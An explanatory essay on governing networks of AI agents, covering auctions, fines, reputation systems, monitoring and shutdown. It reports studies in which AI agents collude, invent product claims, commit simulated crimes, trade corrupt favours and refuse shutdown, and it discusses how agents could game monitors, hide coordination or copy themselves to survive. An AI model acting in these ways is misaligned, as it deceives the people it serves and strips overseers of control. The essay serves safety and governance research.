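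These precedents most strongly support a hybrid network in which people do work that the rest of the network can't replace. Korean lawmakers were able to end martial law partly because Yoon needed soldiers, many of whom were reluctant. If AI agents had done the soldiers' job, the outcome would have depended on whose orders they followed and whether their training had taught them to refuse. The precedents will therefore offer less support as AI systems replace people, even if the network keeps the same structure.

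History offers little guidance for choosing between a network made up only of AI systems and a single well-aligned agent. Dictatorships are a warning against concentrated power, but nobody could choose a dictator's motives before the dictator took office. If developers could reliably choose an AI agent's motives, the record of human rulers would be a poor reason to reject a single agent. Without a reliable way to do so, Madison's advice not to rely on good motives is a reason to prefer several agents with separate interests, provided people can still remove any of them.

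## Rules, markets and institutions for populations of AI agents

A population of AI agents with different owners would need rules, as Madison's separate powers did. Nobody can retrain all the agents, but whoever runs the market where they meet can decide what they may do there, what they must pay for and what happens when they cheat. If good rules can make selfish agents behave well, a network might be safe even with some badly aligned members.

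### How rules can make honesty pay

Economists call the choice of such rules mechanism design. The main difficulty is that participants have private information, such as how much they value something or how carefully they work, and may gain by lying about it. A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is each participant's best strategy.

The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents want an hour on a powerful computer, which is worth £100 to A, £80 to B and £50 to C. If each agent bids what the hour is worth to it, A wins, pays £80 and gains £20.

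No agent can do better by lying, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If A bids £70, it loses the hour and its £20 gain. If A bids £150, the result is the same here, but against a rival bidding £120 it would win and pay £120 for an hour it values at £100. B could win only by bidding over £100, and would then pay £100 for an hour it values at £80. The hour therefore goes to the agent that values it most, even though the auctioneer knew none of the values beforehand.

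This works only if the bidders act separately. If B agrees to stay out of the auction in return for a payment, A wins at C's bid of £50, saves £30, and can give B half of that. The vending machines' cartels kept breaking down because each seller could gain by undercutting the others, but B can't gain by breaking this deal, because to win it would still have to pay more than the hour is worth to it.

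An agent can also pose as several bidders. When there is only one item, extra bids can't lower a buyer's price, although a seller can use a fake bidder to raise it. A buyer can gain from extra bids when there are two items. Suppose the computer is free for two hours. A needs both hours and values the pair at £100, while B values each hour at £40. The usual extension of Vickrey's rule charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part. If both bid honestly, A wins the pair and pays £80.

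Now suppose B registers as two agents, B1 and B2, and each bids £110 for one hour. They win with a total of £220. Without B1, the highest total value the others could get is £110, with B2 getting an hour. B2 still gets its hour when B1 takes part, so B1 appears to leave the others no worse off and pays nothing. The same is true of B2. B therefore gets both hours free, and A, which values them more, gets neither. A person would need accomplices or false papers to do this, but a program can copy itself in seconds.

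Even when every agent bids honestly, an auction serves only the aim its designer chose. For example, if two hospitals' agents bid for a generator, it could go to the hospital with more money, even if that hospital has fewer patients on life support.

### The four layers of "Distributional AGI Safety"

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a patchwork of AI agents.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
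|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make safe behaviour pay and limit what agents can reach | Sandboxes, fees, bonds, circuit breakers, identities |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to interrupt the agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find new kinds of failure while the market is running | Risk indicators, independent investigators, simulated attacks |
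| Regulation | Supply authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on monopoly, international agreements |

No single measure is expected to be enough, so the proposal combines four layers of safeguards and relies on them failing for mostly different reasons. If each layer independently missed one harmful act in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if they all relied on the same activity log, and an agent could falsify it 1 per cent of the time, at least one harmful act in 100 would get past all four.

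The market's outermost safeguard is a gated sandbox. Agents trade inside it but can reach outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks their payments, code or messages before these affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the market is valuable only because it can affect the world, and that each opening that makes it useful could also let something dangerous out.

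Fees make agents pay for harm they do to others. Suppose that 1,000 agents search a shared database, and that every useless duplicate entry costs each agent a tenth of a penny by making searches slower and less accurate. The agent that adds the duplicate causes £1 of harm, so it should pay about £1. Tomašev and colleagues suggest setting the fee automatically by comparing each new entry with those already there, so that an entry that is 95 per cent redundant would be expensive to add and a new, verifiable one would be cheap. They note that redundancy is sometimes desirable. For example, an agent that independently confirms a medical finding produces an entry much like the first, and under a crude fee it would be charged for checking. A spammer might avoid the fee by rewording old material.

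Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would also have to deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. This would help in the case of the caterer who caused a £500,000 injury but had only £60,000. But a bond large enough to cover the damage would keep many small firms out of the market.

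Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when something looked wrong, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group buying up most of the computing power. A mild alarm would raise fees or limit how often particular agents could act, and a severe one would pause all non-essential activity until someone had explained the alarm. Agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers to be secret and to change. However, agents can't obey a rule they don't know about. The market's operators could publish its rules and penalties but keep their detection methods secret, as tax authorities do.

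The monitoring layer would also look for "intelligence cores", groups of agents whose cooperation has become stable and close enough for them to act as one powerful system. Monitors would map which agents deal with each other and look for a tightly connected group that is gaining resources and suddenly solving harder problems. Such groups are difficult to detect when agents can copy themselves, delete themselves or work through others. A successful research team might look much like a dangerous core, so somebody would have to examine what the group was doing.

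### How large must a fine be?

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't rely on training alone. A model may learn a different goal from the one its developer intended, and agents that behave well separately may collude when they interact. They propose changing the payoffs in the agents' environment so that following the rules becomes each agent's best choice.

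A fine deters a selfish agent if its expected cost is greater than what the agent gains by breaking the rule:

p × F > c,

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and c is the gain. Suppose that care costs an agent 5 per cent of its payoff in each round, like the disadvantage that slowly drove careful agents out of the market in the earlier example of competitive drift. If the market catches one breach in ten, then 0.1 × F must exceed 0.05, so the fine has to be more than half a round's payoff.

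| Share of breaches caught | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% of a round's payoff |
| 10% | Half a round's payoff |
| 1% | 5 rounds' payoff |
| 0.1% | 50 rounds' payoff |

If the market also wrongly fines careful agents with probability q, the fine must be larger still, because the condition becomes (p − q) × F > c. With p at 10 per cent and q at 4 per cent, the fine has to exceed 83 per cent of a round's payoff, and careful agents lose on average over 3 per cent of their payoff to wrongful fines.

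Fines are least useful against the worst harms. Suppose an agent expects to earn 100 over its whole future in the market, but would gain 10,000 by seizing control of it. Even if the agent would lose everything by failing, trying has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the agent has nothing more to lose, and nobody could collect a fine after a successful takeover. Preventing such attempts requires making them impossible or admitting only agents that don't want to make them.

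### Identity and reputation

A market can punish an agent only if the agent can be identified. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. In the auction for two hours, this would reveal that B1 and B2 had the same owner, unless B had set up a second company.

A reputation system records how each identity has behaved. An agent with a bad record has an incentive to start again under a new name, so newcomers have to post a bond or accept small jobs until they have earned trust. A further problem with AI agents is that an owner can replace the model behind a trusted identity overnight, and the new model inherits a reputation it did not earn.

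*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI merchants that wrote their own product listings. Under competition, the merchants invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, depending on the model, even when instructed to be honest. The platform couldn't inspect the products and saw only customers' complaints, some of which were mistaken.

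One remedy, lowering a seller's rating in proportion to complaints, also punishes honest sellers. Suppose 5 per cent of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake, so its rating falls by 0.05 each round on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rating also recovers a fifth of the distance to 1 each round, it settles at 0.75, or 3.75 stars out of five. The rule also punishes trusted sellers less for each lie, because customers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often.

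Yang and colleagues therefore ignored complaints up to about the usual rate of mistakes and penalised the rest more heavily when the seller had a high rating. With their settings, the same excess of complaints led to a penalty 4.6 times as large for a seller at the top of the rating scale as for one at the bottom. This protected honest sellers and reduced sales by liars. The AI merchants became much more honest when lying lost them sales, but only if they also got a note, after their rating fell, telling them to reconsider their behaviour. A platform could send this note to another company's agent but couldn't ensure that the agent read it.

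### A fine on AI cartels

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same research group, tested enforced rules in a simulated market. Two AI firms each chose how much of two goods to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but both saw past prices, quantities and profits. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, firms in this position often divided the market, each taking over the good it could make more cheaply.

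The numbers in that earlier study show why. Each good sold at a price of 100 − Q/2, where Q was total output, and each firm could make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If the firms competed, the standard economic model predicts a price of about $63 and a profit of $1,444 per firm per round. If they divided the market, each selling only the good it could make for $40, the price would be $70 and each firm would earn $1,800 per round, $356 more.

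Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In one, the firms had no special rules. In another, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program without a language model monitored the public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating each good. A second program then issued warnings, fines and, as a last resort, suspensions under published rules. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent, and firms could reduce their penalties by competing again.

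In the example above, a 35 per cent fine would be $630, so it would deter collusion only if the program caught the firms at least 57 per cent of the time. If the fine were the full $1,800, the program would need to catch them only about 20 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using three models in six pairings. They scored collusion from 0 to 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
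|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban barely helped, and two firms running GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings through frequent punishment. Firms were sanctioned at least once in 81 of the 90 runs and fined 427 times in total, so the threat alone was seldom enough.

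These results are strong evidence that enforcement changed what the firms did, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The program punished the same two things that the collusion score measured, concentration and specialisation, so firms could have improved their scores by learning to look competitive. Lower profits suggest that they did compete more, but the fines caused some of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game the fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms is a narrow test.

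### Contracts, mediators and punishment

Rules can also help agents keep agreements they would otherwise break. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with six models and four games. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A contract can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the victim with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 2 points whatever the other agent does, and defecting earns 1. A mediator instead plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. If both ask, it cooperates for both. If only one asks, it defects for that agent, so nobody can exploit an agent that uses the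 mediator.

The agents had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and then vote on them. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results from 0 per cent, if everyone defected, to 100 per cent, if everyone cooperated. They also simulated competition among the models, letting those that scored well make up more of the population.

| Rule | Score with an equal mix of models | Score after competition |
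|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

This is the most encouraging result for supporters of a governed network. Competition made the outcome worse when there were no rules, as one would expect from the argument about competitive drift, but it removed the models that cooperated badly when interactions were repeated or agents could use mediators or contracts. However, the experimenters knew every payoff and enforced every contract perfectly, which no real market can do. Reputation worked surprisingly poorly, and a longer record seemed to confuse the agents more than it helped them.

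If punishing cheats leaves an agent worse off, each agent may leave the punishing to others. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, let 18 agents trade goods under eight sets of rules while adding more and more hostile agents. A mediator that carried out trades for both sides worked best, better than a rule that let agents punish cheats at a loss to themselves. The most effective attack on the mediator reduced honest agents' gains by only 13.3 per cent. But the mediator was part of the simulation's software, so the attackers couldn't bribe it or break into it.

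Some agents also ignore punishment. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a simulated town in which ten agents running on Grok models could work, talk and vote, but also punch, threaten, steal and commit arson. In one study, victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere, and a signed record of every action could prove them. An offender gained 80 points of influence from a threat and lost 210 if a report was proven. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, less than the gain. The expected penalty would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than 38 per cent of threats.

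That might not have stopped the main offender, an agent called Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict. Anchor committed 86 per cent of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. After a punishment, the offender typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them. Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it was supposed to create, so losing points didn't discourage it. The deterrence condition assumes that an agent cares about the fine, but an agent with an unusual goal may not.

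Prevention worked much better. A system that refused every criminal action before it took effect blocked all 124 attempts in eight runs. In another run, which allowed a limited number of crimes, agents that had used up their allowance of threats started punching instead. A market that prevents only the harms its designers have thought of may therefore redirect agents to other harms.

### Is a network easier to govern?

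Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI. To align a single AGI, people have to understand and shape thinking they can't see. In a market of agents, they can make rules about visible transactions, divide responsibilities and slow dangerous activity.

In the four-agent financial analysis, when one agent extracts a company's revenue and passes it to another, a rule can require a check on the figure before anyone uses it. A single model might do both steps in its hidden reasoning and show only the final report. But people can also control a single agent's visible actions, such as payments, messages and commands, so the network's advantage is limited to the extra steps that become visible when agents have to hand work to one another.

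Those steps are visible only if the agents use the channels that monitors watch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were officially working alone, so a map of their authorised dealings would have shown no connections, even while about 1,200 of them were sharing a message board. Agents can also coordinate through prices, as the simulated sellers did. Rules about outcomes can help, since the program that fined the two firms didn't need to find a secret message. But it needed a standard of normal competition, and there may not be one for a new kind of market run by agents more capable than people.

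Visible transactions can also have hidden meanings. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that their system can refuse a forbidden action but can't tell whether a permitted message is misleading. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that, when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents do and what would be best for the group. Agents that care about the group can close it. Good rules therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, the need for a network's members to be aligned.

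### Agents outside the market

A market's rules apply only to agents that join it. If safety checks cost members 5 per cent of their payoff, customers may move to a cheaper market without checks, so membership has to be worth more than it costs. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge higher prices, which requires customers who can recognise safety and want to pay for it. They also call for international agreements so that no country becomes a haven for dangerous agents.

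Governments could instead make membership hard to avoid by requiring banks and cloud computing companies to deal only with registered agents. This would be effective against ordinary businesses, but less so against an agent running on stolen computers or owned by a government.

### Too many cases for people to check

The sandbox relies on people to approve actions with serious consequences, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate them. Reading the Hugging Face agents' messages would have taken about 29 people working full-time, and a large market could produce far more to check. Agents could also double the reviewers' work by making twice as many borderline transactions, perhaps to hide one that mattered. Charging for each review would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest agents from asking for help.

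Rules have to change as well. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and customs take months or years to change. Rules that update automatically could keep up, but they add that institutions work only while participants accept them as legitimate. People may not accept rules that change too fast for them to read.

### Who controls the rule-maker?

Whoever enforces the rules has great power over everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues say their proposal needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture this enforcement and use it as a weapon.

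Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the system that blocked crimes and judged reports. When this host was honest, the agents committed no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes, and it rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. The victims complained more on the second day than on the first, but no agent proposed removing any of the host's agents.

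They then replaced the host with a shared record. An organisation's action took effect only if every other organisation accepted it as valid. The same cheating now produced no crimes and no false convictions. This result mostly followed from the design, which two of the researchers had helped to create, and the agents had no way to attack the record. The design also lets one dishonest organisation block everyone else's legitimate actions by refusing to accept them.

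AI officials can become corrupt too. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that five of six models traded private favours when the role of manager came with a salary. Claude did so even without a salary, while GPT-4o never did. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) found that in simulated governments, the way authority was divided often mattered more than which model was used. With GPT-5 mini, the share of runs with a serious breach of the rules ranged from 30 per cent under the structure with the most distributed oversight to 87.5 per cent under another. But one small Qwen model broke the rules in every run under every structure.

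An authority that could enforce its rules against any group of superintelligent agents would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. People would need to keep it aligned, which appears to bring back the problem that a distributed system was supposed to avoid. But the authority might be much simpler than the agents it governs. The program that detected collusion used fixed calculations, and the shared record only checked whether each action was on a permitted list. People can inspect such programs far more thoroughly than they can inspect a general agent, although the programs would still have to withstand attacks by superintelligent agents.

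A simple authority can count transactions and hold bonds, but it can't judge whether a new drug design is safe or whether an agent has kept a complicated contract. For these tasks, Tomašev and colleagues propose AI judges from independent organisations. A judge of superintelligent work may need to be about as capable as the agents it judges, and people would have to align it without being able to check its decisions themselves. Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes and didn't collude, but the network's members already had to meet those same conditions.

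## Switching off a system that has no centre

If rules and judges fail to control a population of AI agents, people may need to switch some or all of them off. With a single agent, the main worry is that it will resist. A network may keep running even if no member resists, because nobody can reach every part of it or because people depend too heavily on what it does. A system is corrigible if it lets the people with authority over it correct it or shut it down, and most research on corrigibility has dealt with single agents.

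### Why an agent might accept an off switch

An agent can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it may resist shutdown even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how doubt about what people want could give it a reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot has three options:

- Act at once, which is worth U to the human.
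- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure of U. If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose an agent wants to change a railway timetable. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the change is worth +10 to passengers and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits for a human to decide, the human will block the change if it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The agent gains 4 by deferring to the human.

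For this to work, the agent must want what is good for the human, be unsure what that is, and expect the human to judge correctly. The assumption about human judgment is the hardest to rely on. If the human is right with probability q, waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which beats acting only if q is above 0.6. An agent that was 95 per cent sure of its plan would wait only for a human who was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A superintelligent agent could easily have more confidence in its own plans than in our judgment of them, and so have no reason to wait. Sometimes it would be right not to wait, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

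*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out two further assumptions, that the game is played only once and that asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. If asking about the timetable reduced the payoff by 5, waiting would be worth only 1 and the agent would act.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents and proves that a group of individually corrigible agents isn't always corrigible. The agents choose simultaneously whether to act, wait or switch off. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and if no equilibrium includes an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait.

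In the simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries' cyber-defence systems. Both detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can respond at once or wait for its government. The table gives system 1's payoff first. A system that switches off always gets 0.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
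| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is corrigible on its own. The same is true of system 2. If both wait, they get 6 each and neither gains by acting alone. But if each expects the other to act, both will act, because each then gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. System 1 should wait only if it thinks the chance that system 2 will wait is more than one in three. The governments could test the systems separately, find both obedient, and still see both act in a crisis.

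Rivalry between countries causes this failure, but agents with the same goal and the same overseer can fail too. In another example from the paper, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm and answer to the same marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the profit is 0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly.

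| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Each agent would wait if it were alone, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. When both are present, they both act, although each expects to do better if neither does. If one agent waits, the manager can run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent believes is bad. Agent 1 launches its campaign to prevent this, and agent 2 then does better by launching too.

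Corrigibility does compose if the value of several actions is the sum of their separate values. The other agents' contribution is then the same whichever option an agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. But a small departure from this can make an agent act when it would otherwise wait. With the paper's settings, an agent waits only if it expects its action to add between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 will wait. If two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15, that agent expects to add 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it acts too.

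Agrawal and colleagues report such failures with many ways of combining values and consider them the norm. Their advertising example is a marginal case, though, because each agent prefers waiting by only 0.01 even when it is alone. The example also depends on the manager making mistakes, since an agent could never lose by waiting if the manager always chose the best option. And the agents in the model can't communicate. Real agents might agree to wait, perhaps under enforced contracts like those Tewolde and colleagues tested, but they might also agree to act.

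Other theoretical work is more encouraging. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) found specific cases where designers can make several agents corrigible by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims to guarantee that an agent and any new agents it creates are corrigible. Such a guarantee could help with a swarm that grew from one well-designed agent, but not with agents that other people built.

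### A driver who is afraid to brake

Agents can also learn to prevent interruptions without anyone intending it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars learn by trial and error, earning rewards for arriving quickly and penalties for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a crash. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it, even when there is snow on the road.

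Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 how a single agent could learn as though nobody ever interrupted it. That isn't enough when there are several agents, because one agent can learn from the interruptions to another. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents that see everyone's actions can avoid the problem if interruptions don't affect how they update their estimates. Agents that see only their own actions also need a signal that tells them when an interruption has happened, so they can discard what they experienced during it.

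A company could easily send this signal to its own agents, but in an open market, owners would have to tell their competitors whenever they stopped an agent. The proofs are also for simple learners that store a value for each action in each situation, and language models learn differently. Language models may still develop a similar problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents could tie them more closely to their current goals and make them less corrigible.

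### Four reasons a network may keep running

Even if every agent in a network would accept shutdown, the network may keep running for any of four reasons:

- Authority: nobody has the right or the power to order every part to stop.
- Redundancy: the remaining parts can replace those that people switch off.
- Dependence: people rely on the network so much that stopping it would do serious harm.
- Fixed rules: the network runs on software that nobody can change.

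*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the usual off button with a request to shut down in specified circumstances. This suits a network better, because people can send a request to thousands of agents at once. But even when requests are easy to send, agents with different owners need to know whose requests to obey. If they obeyed any stranger, they would be easy to sabotage.

A stop order also has to reach the agents doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to track every task that one agent hands to another, and to let some automated overseers stop agents faster than people could. Small gaps in the records would leave some agents out of reach. Suppose an agent gives work to five others, each of those gives work to five more, and this continues for four levels, so that there are 780 agents below the first. If the records miss 1 per cent of the handovers, an order that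 follows the recorded links will fail to reach about 29 of them on average.

The Conficker worm shows how redundancy can help a network survive. It appeared in 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, forming a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. In 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers largely cut the attackers off from it. Six years later, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned them. The coalition had made the botnet much less dangerous, but removing it would have required the owners to clean every infected machine.

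A developer that withdraws an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download, can't delete other people's copies. Even a limited release may be irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. If people had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 1,000 running copies, ten would survive on average. If the number of copies then doubled every day, there would be 1,000 again within a week.

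People may also be unwilling to stop a network they depend on. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Switching off AI agents that ran the same services could do as much damage, and people who expected this might wait too long to do it. Hospitals and airlines could reduce the damage by regularly practising a day's work without their agents.

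### Tornado Cash

The US government's attempt to stop Tornado Cash shows what can happen when nobody can change a system's rules. Tornado Cash makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. It runs on Ethereum through smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court judgment, recounts how the developers could at first change the main contracts but gave up this power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that made at least 20 contracts permanently unchangeable. Holders of a special token can vote on some optional features, but not on these contracts.

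On 8 August 2022, the U.S. Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, which it said criminals had used to launder more than $7 billion. Its smart contracts kept running after the ban. Six users sued, and a district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023. An appeals court unanimously reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. Judge Don Willett wrote that the unchangeable contracts were not the property of any foreign person or organisation, so a law that let the government block such property didn't cover them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, as it told the district court in a filing (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025).

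The sanctions had worked in part. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that transaction volume fell by about 72 per cent and that usage stayed low. But the money held in the contracts eventually rose above its earlier level in all but the largest of the pools studied.

Ethereum was also less decentralised than it seemed. Specialists called builders assemble most of the blocks of transactions that Ethereum adds to its record. After the 2023 ruling, some large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them. If those two had also left them out, Tornado Cash would have become slower to use, but not impossible.

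BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* observes that many decentralised organisations keep some control over their software, so the court's reasoning would probably not protect them. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* adds that the government can still prosecute the people involved. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. But the court could not make him change the contracts, because he no longer had the power to do so.

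Even unchangeable contracts depend on the people who maintain the shared record they run on. In 2016, after someone took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund on Ethereum, most of the network adopted new software that reversed the theft. A minority refused and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic. Participants in a network without a central authority can therefore overrule its software if enough of them agree, but those who disagree may keep running the old version.

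### How stock exchanges stop trading

Stock exchanges regularly stop markets that have millions of independent participants. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges paused trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and resumed it each time.

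Very short pauses can be effective against machines. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated selling helped drive share prices down within minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then steadied and began to recover.

These halts work because the exchanges have clear authority, the trades have to pass through them, and everyone knows in advance when trading will stop and restart. A short pause also does little harm. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent markets could have the same advantages, but they would not stop agents that use unauthorised channels, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. A trading halt also leaves the traders' computers running, so it gives people time to think but does not remove a dangerous participant.

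A badly designed halt can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market could close. Like the two cyber-defence systems, each investor had a reason to act early because the others might. AI agents that saw a shutdown coming could similarly rush to finish their tasks.

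### Chips, power, networks and payment

Conficker could run on an ordinary home computer, but the most capable AI models can't. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, the combined memory of about 42 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. A server that can hold such a model may draw 10 kilowatts. At that rate, a network of 10,000 servers would use 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, and would be hard to hide.

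Agents also need network connections and a way to pay for computing. Governments and companies can cut off any of these without controlling the agents. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments can also limit how fast a network grows.

None of these measures is complete. A ban on chip sales doesn't affect chips already in use. A data centre that runs dangerous agents may also store hospital records, and agents that run in ten countries may require ten governments to act. More efficient models could weaken the physical limits too. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after five years a 31-gigabyte model would match a 1,000-gigabyte model from today, and it could run on one high-end gaming card.

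### Stopping part of a network

A single agent is easier to find than a network and usually has one owner who can order it to stop. However, a capable agent might resist. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language models refused shutdown in order to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow it. An agent might also copy itself to other computers, creating a redundant network whose members share a goal and a reason to resist.

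People can often stop part of a network and leave the rest running, so they can justify acting on weaker evidence. Suppose a suspected fault would cause £20 billion of damage, and shutting down the whole system would prevent this but cost £1 billion. A shutdown is worthwhile on average if the chance that the fault is real is above 5 per cent. If people could prevent the damage by isolating a tenth of the network for £100 million, that would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.5 per cent.

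This advantage depends on knowing which tenth to isolate and on the other members not sharing the fault. Members with different designs are less likely to fail at the same time, so those still working can keep essential services running during repairs. The owner of a single agent could get some of the same benefit by withdrawing the agent's access to one service at a time, such as payments, if the agent complied.

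### Who may order a shutdown

The European Union's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and to fine a provider that refuses. But a provider can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

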